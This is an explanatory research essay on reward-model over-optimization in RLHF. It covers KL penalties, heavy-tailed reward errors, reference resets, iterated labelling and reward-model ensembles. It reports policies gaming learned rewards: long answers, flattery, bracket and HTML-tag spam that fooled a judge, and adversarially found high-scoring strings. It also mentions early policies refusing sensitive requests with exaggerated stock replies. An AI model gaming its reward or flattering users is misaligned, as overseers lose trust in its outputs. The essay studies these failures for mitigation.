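Fresh labels change the curve itself. Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if developers split a run into k equal stages and fitted a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same, and the distances covered in the stages add up, then

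R = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

The extra term, b × d × ln k, is the benefit of refitting, and it grows with distance. It moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. This surely overstates the benefit for large k, and the team, which had not tested the prediction, expects the formula to fail once stages become very short. Under the formula, new labels raise the curve, while a penalty selects a point on it.

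However, refitting doesn't recover everything. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to ordinary noise in the reward model, since choosing the highest-scoring answers always means choosing some whose scores are too high by chance. Their formula includes this loss in a, which refitting doesn't change.

The gold model's labels are also correct by definition, so the experiment covers a reward model that mispredicts labellers' preferences but not the 2019 problem, in which labellers rewarded copying that the researchers did not want.

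### When errors have heavy tails

Gao and colleagues measured what happened in one setting. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what a KL penalty can guarantee in principle. It treats the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error, and what the penalty can guarantee depends on how rare very large errors are.

A distribution has a *light tail* if its chance of exceeding a value t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^−t, as t grows, and a *heavy tail* if it falls more slowly than every exponential, such as 1/t³. Suppose the reference policy's ordinary outputs score 0 on average, and it produces rare exploits with very high scores. The trained policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it uses one exploit just often enough to raise its average score by 10.

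| Exploit's score | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence if the reference probability is 1/score³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the reference probability is e^−score (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, raising the score by 10 points always takes about 10 nats of KL divergence. With the heavy tail, the divergence required falls towards zero as the exploit becomes more extreme, because the policy needs to produce it less often and its reference probability doesn't fall fast enough to compensate. No β is large enough, and no limit on the divergence tight enough, to prevent this. In the last row, 99.999% of the outputs are what the reference policy would have written, so the true reward has barely moved even though the score is high.

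Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Independence is a strong condition. In one counterexample, the reward model scores very good and very bad outputs correctly and makes errors only on mediocre ones. The errors average zero and have a light tail, but they are spread more widely than the true reward, so the highest-scoring outputs are nearly all mediocre ones with large positive errors. Stronger selection for high scores eventually yields outputs no better than average.

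To see which case applies in practice, the team tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each, and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's result on random tokens was ambiguous. The team also ran an attack algorithm that searches for high-scoring strings. The best string it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that used this string in 1% of its outputs would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers every time.

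That is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Light tails also don't explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues saw, which they should have prevented if errors were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are linked, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

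They also prove only that disastrous policies with a small divergence exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm, and they expect that reward and divergence would more often grow together. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward model's scores. A cap has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent would then ignore very large gains and losses.

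### Gibberish is expensive, length is cheap

A KL penalty works well against exploits like the string that the attack algorithm found. A policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from the pretrained policy. At β = 0.03, the value used for Reddit posts in 2019, the penalty would be about 40 standard deviations of reward.

The KL penalty is much smaller for habits that are already common, as the copying by summarization models in 2019 showed. If a habit appears in a share f of the reference policy's outputs, making it universal can add as little as ln(1/f) nats of KL. If one answer in ten is long, always writing long answers adds 2.3 nats, a penalty of 0.07 standard deviations of reward at the same β. If one answer in twenty opens by flattering the person who asked, always doing so adds 3 nats. If the reward model slightly overrates either habit, the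 extra reward can easily exceed the penalty.

Length is the best-documented case. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their largest tested reward model preferred the edited versions. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other InstructGPT experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

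A tighter limit on KL divergence may even make exploitation worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. Smaller models, and models with a tighter KL limit, relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but it did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

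This makes sense if a policy limited to a small divergence first makes the changes that raise reward most per unit of divergence. Flattery should follow the same pattern, though none of these experiments measured it. Raising β is a poor remedy for such habits, because it would suppress most of the useful changes before it suppressed a habit that the reference policy already has. Fixing them requires better comparisons or clearer instructions to labellers.

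### Light training may need no penalty

Reward model exploitation may not matter much if training stops early enough. Under the formula from Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning, a policy at half the KL divergence that maximizes gold reward already has 95% of the peak gold reward, and one at a quarter has 85%. Stopping early therefore loses little gold reward, provided that developers know roughly where the peak is.

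On this view, the explicit penalty is also unnecessary. When training changes the policy only a little, any method that raises the reward while limiting the change can probably be made to work. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, so a well-tuned PPO run can do without the KL term in the reward. Gao and colleagues left it out of nearly all their PPO experiments. They noticed that PPO's built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why. If developers are still collecting labels, changing the policy slowly also gives them time to update the reward model.

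Much depends on how well a run is tuned. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, smaller training steps fixed only some of the models trained without a reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadrupled the divergence. Developers also have to find where quality peaks, and because real projects have no gold model, they have to ask people to judge the outputs, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

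### Moving the reference policy

Researchers have recently questioned whether staying near the original model is what protects quality. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested *reference resets*, an existing technique that replaces the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. The penalty then slows each stage of training but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original model over many stages.

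The experiments trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Training used a version of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The figures below show how often the gold model scored the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | Fixed reference policy | Reference resets |
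|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resetting the reference policy should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. The best policy against reference ρ is proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the new best policy is proportional to ρ × exp(2r/β), which is the target for the original reference with half the original β. After i stages, the target is the one for β/i. Yet when Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties on the smaller Pythia model, none matched the resets. Since the target was the same, the difference must come from how training moved towards it.

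Their explanation is that sharp changes in reward around the policy are a sign of errors in the reward model. If two similar answers get very different scores, one score is probably wrong, since similar answers seldom differ that much in quality. A policy on a narrow peak in the reward has therefore probably found an error. In their runs, the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters, spiked after each reset while the score climbed. Once the score levelled off, the gradient shrank. The reward model's predictions on the policy's current outputs also became more accurate without retraining, because the policy had moved to a region where the reward model was more often right.

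The team then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on steep gradients, which they call *gradient regularization*. On a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with this method, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. They stopped all these runs early based on win rate, so the KL penalty helped here beyond the effect of early stopping. One possible reason for the conflict with Gao and colleagues is that this version of GRPO lacks PPO's limit on each update, which makes the KL penalty matter more.

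The same small GPT model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so a quirk of that model could have inflated any of these figures. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward model could have broad, flat regions where its scores are wrong, and that their method might steer a policy into one. Flattery could be an example, if the reward model consistently overrates it in every kind of answer.

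### Answers that a program can check

The penalty's role is easier to see in tasks that don't need a learned reward. If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's final answer. Training on such checks, known as *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, produced much of the progress in reasoning models. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on school-level maths problems, once with a rule-based check of the answer and its format, and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge, which was given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

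| Source of reward | Model | Before training | No protection | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

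With the rule-based check, the KL penalty did not help one model and lowered the other's score by eight points. With the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty lost almost all its initial ability while its judge score rose sharply. The judge gave high ratings to outputs full of surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. Adding the penalty prevented the loss of ability. The results for the larger model come from one run each, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

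A rule-based check isn't perfect either. Without protection, the smaller model put too much weight on the easy reward for correct formatting. On a harder set of problems, unprotected training kept improving accuracy on the easiest questions while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, but it looks more like uneven learning, because every rewarded answer was correct.

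Developers of large models have largely come to the same view of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it when training on rule-based rewards, while a Kimi team kept it in 2025 for stability. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert reports that GLM-5 has no penalty and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. He explains that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

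Developers have brought back some of the abandoned protection in another form. Agents that use tools may act for 20 or more turns before they earn a reward, and the copy of the model that generates those turns can differ slightly from the copy in training. Lambert says developers of such agents now worry about drift between the two copies and ignore tokens on which the copies differ too much. His team found that a small KL penalty made a terminal-using agent's collapses less severe but lowered its reward, so they left the penalty out.

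Developers dropped the KL penalty where the reward no longer came from a learned model. This suggests that, of the three purposes Ziegler and colleagues gave it, keeping the policy where the reward model was valid mattered most in practice. The inference is uncertain, since developers also dropped the penalty because it slowed learning, and Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to stay near the starting model anyway. A checker for maths answers also protects fluency in a way that a sentiment classifier did not, because a solution has to be fairly coherent to reach the right answer. But open-ended writing still has no checker, so its reward comes from a reward model or a judge that a policy can exploit.

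## Did language-model training stop updating the reward model?

Developers of chat models kept refitting their reward models after the move to batches, but between training runs instead of during them. Anthropic refitted its reward models about once a week in 2022, and Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model as new human comparisons came in. Researchers have since simulated repeated rounds of refitting to measure how much exploitation of the reward model it prevents, and a Google DeepMind team has gone back to continuous updating.

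### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They called their method "iterated online" RLHF, which gives "online" yet another meaning. Each round trained a new policy instead of continuing with the old one, so this was batched labelling. A round had three steps:

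1. The team put its best policies into a chat interface, where crowdworkers talked to them and picked the better of two replies at each turn.
2. The team added these comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained new reward models.
3. It trained new policies against the new reward models, and the next round began.

The cycle repeated roughly weekly for about five weeks and produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. The largest continuous runs of 2019 refitted the reward model at least once every 3,200 labels, so the number of labels between updates had hardly grown. But training runs no longer had to wait for people's answers.

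Bai and colleagues wanted new labels because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. To show this, they split an earlier set of comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and checked its progress with the second. The two models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first scored the policy higher than the second did. Bai and colleagues attributed this gap to a lack of high-scoring replies in the training data, which a policy trained to score highly could supply.

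They tested the idea with two runs that had the same settings and number of comparisons, about 44,000. One reward model learned only from replies by the starting model, as in one-round labelling. The other learned from an equal mixture of replies from the starting model, the starting model with an early reward model picking its best reply (usually out of 16), and the policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

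This is better evidence than the 2019 comparison in one respect, because the two arms differed only in their data. But each arm had only one run. Also, only a third of the mixture came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so picking the best of 16 replies may account for some of the gain. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of the policy.

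Anthropic relied very little on the KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. A 0.1-point difference moves the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They still used PPO, which limits how much each update changes the policy.

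### Problems that new rounds did not fix

Even the final reward models, trained on all the rounds, overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the policy. New labels had covered the policy's replies, but much of the error came from training prompts that were unlike the conversations the policy would have with people. During training, the policy wrote a single reply to a conversation that other models had written. When crowdworkers tested it, the models being tested had also written all the earlier replies.

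The team's instructions to crowdworkers caused other problems. To collect data on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. The reward model could learn from these comparisons what to avoid, but little about how to answer a dangerous request well. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. More such comparisons would not have helped much, because a flat refusal may already be the least harmful reply. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and recommended asking people to choose the best reply instead.

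Crowdworkers also often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, since nobody expected them to check facts. Another week of labels from the same people would presumably have rewarded such replies again, just as more labels had rewarded copied sentences in 2019.

### Five versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five versions of a chat model with up to 70 billion parameters. Labels arrived in weekly batches, and each batch let Meta train better reward models and gave it more prompts. Every new version started from the same base model.

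Meta trained the early versions of Llama 2-Chat with *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, a simpler method than PPO. The latest model writes several answers to each prompt, and supervised training teaches it to produce the one that the reward model scores highest. After the fourth version, Meta added PPO with a KL penalty. For the largest model, the penalty coefficient β was 0.005, a sixth of the value that Ziegler and colleagues had used for Reddit posts, with reward scores on a similar scale. Meta also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training.

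The third version learned only from answers written by the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Training only on the newest outputs keeps the data current, but the model can lose skills that those outputs don't use. For later versions, the researchers included the best answers from every earlier version, which they say solved the problem.

To check for exploitation, the researchers also scored their models with a more general reward model, trained on public datasets. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and the researchers hypothesised that repeated updating might be helping to prevent this. They had no version without repeated updating for comparison, and the KL penalty and early stopping could have had the same effect. In a comparison with ChatGPT, Meta's own reward models also gave its chat model a larger lead than GPT-4 did as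 judge. That might reflect mild exploitation, or just the reward models' preference for the style of answer Meta had trained them on.

Information about newer systems is limited. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites Anthropic's and Meta's results as evidence that repeated rounds improve models, but notes that outsiders can't fully access the data, models or training details. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that developers now call preference data "on-policy" if it comes from the current family of models, which is a looser standard than requiring it to come from the current policy. Lambert adds that outsiders don't know how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people rather than other models.

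### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured reward-model exploitation from one round to the next. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the latest policy, then the team trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

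The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 nats lost only 0.02 points of reward. The experiment therefore tested fresh labels with almost no help from the penalty.

The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, mostly in the first three. In the first round, gold scores collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round they stayed positive even at large divergences, but the reward model still slightly overrated the policy in every configuration. Average scores also understated the problem. When the team compared the full spread of the two models' scores, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round.

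Wolf and colleagues varied three things.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000 labels was worse, but still much better than using the first round's. Both of those reward models had 1,000 labels, so the later one did better because of which policy's answers it was trained on. The first round may have been an unusually weak baseline, though, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

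Averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models trained so far did no better than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, combining scores did nearly as well as pooling all the labels.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the least reliable. After these policies over-optimized in the second round, their average gold score never rose above zero again. Starting from a blend of the old and new parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had over-optimized badly did not recover.

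The last result differs from the Atari experiments, where exploitation under continuous labelling was temporary. Wolf and colleagues suggest that long optimization had left too little variety in the policies' answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a policy still produces, so even with a corrected reward model, there may have been no better answers to reinforce. The Atari reward models changed every few hours, perhaps before exploitation could take over a policy's behaviour completely.

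It also counts against the prediction that Gao and colleagues derived for refitting in stages. Their formula assumes that each stage continues from where the last one stopped, and that arrangement did worst in this experiment. The models were tiny by current standards and a program produced the labels, so the ranking of methods could change at larger scale. For instance, blending worked better with the larger reward models.

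### Continuous labelling returns

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) compared one-round, periodic and continuous labelling, starting each time from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. The Google DeepMind team used up to 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

| Method | Whose answers the labeller compares | When the reward model and policy change |
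|---|---|---|
| One-round | The starting policy's | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy's | Every 400 batches, both retrained from their starting points on all labels so far |
| Continuous | The current policy's | Slightly, after every batch |
| Continuous with uncertainty | The current policy's, choosing the pair whose outcome the reward model is least sure of | Slightly, after every batch |

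The periodic method is close to what Anthropic did in 2022. Each round uses 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, so 200,000 prompts allow about eight rounds. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods work better but eventually require too much retraining to be practical. Continuous updating avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models instead of training new ones.

Continuous training had a problem of its own. In earlier versions, quality rose for a number of batches and then collapsed, even though new labels kept arriving. Going back to an earlier copy of the policy, or training in smaller steps, avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The team's solution was a small change to the policy update. For a pair of answers, let p be the reward model's estimate of the chance that the first beats the second. The first answer's probability then moves in proportion to

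p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number that the team calls an "affirmative nudge". If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the update pushes the better answer up with strength 0.2 and the worse one down with strength 0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the strengths become 0.25 up and 0.15 down.

The team showed that the nudge prevents the collapse but did not explain why. One possibility is that making an answer less likely makes other text more likely, some of which may be nonsense the policy has never written. The nudge slightly favours whatever the policy did write, and because the team had the policy sample each token from the five most likely, those answers were usually fairly ordinary.

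The update also includes a KL penalty, but without a fixed reference policy. The reference, or *anchor*, is a running average of the policy's own parameters:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × current policy

with η between 0 and 1. If η were 0.99, the anchor would take about 69 updates to move halfway to a policy that had stopped changing. Like the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested, this slows the policy down without limiting how far it can eventually go. The penalty also measures the divergence in the opposite order from the usual one, KL(anchor, policy). That makes it largest when the policy stops using tokens that the anchor still considers likely, so it mainly protects variety.

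Without the nudge, the method collapsed despite this penalty and a fresh set of labels every 64 prompts. The reward model was also still needed. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, they got some improvement over one-round labelling but far less than with one. A reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, and after each batch of labels the team also trained the policy on 64 more prompts using only the reward model's scores.

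### How the system chose its questions

The best method used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pair of answers to show the labeller. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The team attached 100 small extra networks to the reward model, adding well under 5% to its parameter count. Each network predicted which answer in a pair the labeller would prefer, and the labeller saw the pair on which these predictions varied most.

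For example, one prompt was to classify a remark about getting water from food as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between them would give the reward model almost no information about the right answer. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Ziegler and colleagues counted this kind of selection as an advantage of batches. A continuous system can also do it by generating 16 answers and asking for feedback on two, but this takes more computation.

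With uncertainty-guided selection, continuous labelling reached a given quality with fewer than 20,000 labels, while one-round labelling needed more than 200,000. Quality here is the chance that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

This gain of more than ten times comes from combining continuous updates, the nudge and the choice of questions, not from fresh labels alone. Asghari and colleagues plot separate curves for plain continuous and periodic labelling but give no figures for them, writing only that all the alternatives do "much better" than one-round labelling. The headline comparison is also weak evidence about periodic labelling, because at 20,000 labels that method is still in its first round and all its labels are for the starting policy's responses.

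### How far the tenfold gain can be trusted

This experiment used a simulator instead of human labellers. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, scored each answer, and a program drew the winner at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. This is more realistic than a labeller that always picks the higher score, and the simulator is much larger than the model in training. But the same simulator also judged the results, so a policy that learned its quirks would look better than it was.

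Real annotators would also be less consistent and much slower. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 labels mean about 312 updates, and each has to wait for the one before. With the half-hour turnaround of 2019, the waiting alone would take six and a half days, or 65 days for 200,000 labels. A program answers almost at once, so the experiment avoids the delays and quality-control problems that led OpenAI to give up continuous labelling.

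Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion one-round labels, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted the same type of curve to both methods,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly it rises from there. The projection extends the best method's curve to five times the 200,000 labels in the experiment, and the one-round curve to 5,000 times that number.

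The projected gain at a million labels is sensitive to small errors in b. For the gain to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for one-round labelling. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230 times. The formula also assumes that one-round labelling would eventually approach a 100% win rate. If exploitation of the frozen reward model made one-round labelling level off before that, no number of one-round labels would be enough to match the new method. The tenfold gain was measured in simulation, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about data that nobody has collected.

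### When one round of labels can't be enough

One-round labelling is certain to fail only if the best policy would write things that the starting policy almost never writes. Even 60,000 comparisons, which cover 120,000 answers, have an 89% chance of missing a kind of answer that the starting policy writes once in a million tries. If they miss it, the labels can't show whether people would like such answers.

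The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how easily training can make rare answers common. Under the optimal policy, an answer that was initially a million times rarer than an ordinary one becomes equally common if its score is higher by β × ln(1,000,000), or 13.8β. OpenAI's best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, the rare answer needs a score only 0.28 higher, which corresponds to people preferring it 57% of the time. At β = 2, it would need a score 28 points higher, an advantage that no human preference could plausibly justify.

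With the small penalties that developers use, the best policy may lie far outside what one round of labels covers. Fresh labels add little under a strong penalty, which fits the tie on the 2019 story-writing tasks. Training usually stops well before it reaches the best policy, which also reduces the need for new labels.

New labels help only if they come from informative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how several existing algorithms can fail to make such comparisons. These algorithms are *optimistic*, meaning they favour answers that could turn out to be good, given how little is known about them. In the paper's example, one answer is good and two are equally bad. If early comparisons happen to miss the good answer, the algorithm's estimate of how the bad answers compare with it stays uncertain, so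 the algorithm keeps choosing the bad ones. But it compares them with each other, which never resolves that uncertainty.

They prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays well short of the best one for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the highest possible reward. If R is 20 times β, that is more than 240 million rounds.

Comparing each new answer with one from the reference policy doesn't fix the problem if that policy is poor, because every decent answer beats it and the labels don't show which decent answer is best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so the standard rises as training goes on. They prove that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero under this scheme. Meta had done something similar with Llama 2 for practical reasons, sampling from both the new and the previous version in the next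 round of labelling to check for regressions and get more varied answers.

The proof covers a fixed list of possible answers and no prompts, and its bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of answers. A chat model can write an enormous number of distinct texts, so the bound is far too loose to predict how many labels it would need. A reward model that generalises between similar texts should need far fewer labels than the bound implies, but the proof doesn't account for such generalisation.

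## Which safeguards from the early experiments were kept, dropped or brought back?

The game-playing experiments of 2017 and 2018 had four safeguards against a faulty reward model besides fresh labels. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models and asked annotators about the clips on which those models disagreed. They could also check their results against the game score, which the reward model did not affect. Ibarz and colleagues tested finished reward models by training new agents on them. In both projects, people saw the agent's behaviour while it trained.

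Language-model developers stopped averaging reward models and replaced the game score with more human judgments. Because labelling was done in batches, labellers no longer saw a policy's output until its run was over. Researchers have since returned to averaging, with partial success. In 2025, after releasing a model that flattered its users, OpenAI promised to examine its models' behaviour more closely.

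### Asking about disagreements

Christiano and colleagues used an *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same job. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of their rescaled scores as the reward.

The ensemble also helped choose which pairs of clips to show annotators. The program drew ten times as many pairs as needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. If three models put the chance that a person prefers clip A at 90%, 50% and 10%, at least two are wrong, and the person's answer will help correct them. If all three put it at 50%, the clips are probably about equally good, and the answer adds little.

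Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to ask about by how much several reward models disagreed. They called this method crude, and some tasks went better when they chose pairs at random. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that the method did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they went back to random pairs and a single reward model. The method had therefore shown no clear benefit on games before OpenAI built its first large language-model system. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues also trained their policies against a single reward model.

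An early test on language models was also discouraging. According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the 2018 Atari system, found in 2022 that questions chosen by an ensemble did no better than random ones. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

### Using disagreement to lower the reward

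An ensemble can also make the reward more conservative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes experiments with five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A much larger gold model supplied the labels and scored the results. In some runs the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often people disagree.

The team combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The invented scores below show how these differ. The third method subtracts half the variance here, the multiple that worked best when the team picked the highest-scoring of many sampled answers.

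| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With averaging alone, one badly mistaken reward model can make an exploit score higher than a sound answer. The two cautious rules prevent this, but no rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

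With best-of-n sampling and correct labels, all three rules for combining an ensemble's scores avoided over-optimization and raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With some labels flipped, the gain reached about 75%, but plain averaging over-optimized. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two more cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with β at 0.01, stopped it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably, so using an ensemble allowed a penalty 20 times weaker.

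These results probably overstate how well ensembles work, because randomly flipped labels don't push every reward model in one direction, whereas real labellers share habits, such as a taste for longer answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced exploitation in both reinforcement learning and the reranking of finished answers, but some exploits survived because every member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they are expensive because they require pretraining several models from scratch.

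### How many opinions an ensemble contains

Afrin and Shihab work out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging J models reduces the variance to σ²/J if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical (ρ = 1). In between, the ensemble reduces variance as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would.

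In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The panel's true worth may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

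They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every reward model. Suppose every model adds a point for flattery. The scores would be the same if flattery really made answers one point better, so developers need evidence from outside the ensemble to tell the two cases apart.

Choosing questions by disagreement has the same problem. If every ensemble member overrates an exploit in the same way, the members don't disagree about it, so the program would rarely show it to annotators, whereas random sampling does so once the policy uses the exploit often enough.

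Afrin and Shihab then had five judges pick the best of 32 answers, written by a small language model, to each of 120 school-level maths problems. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, and the average of all five scores did so for 10%. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have given about 37%. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including the cautious rules, did not do measurably better than the average. This is a much weaker test than the earlier one, which picked from as many as 12,500 answers, and the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, but it suggests that a panel of judges can be wrong together most of the time.

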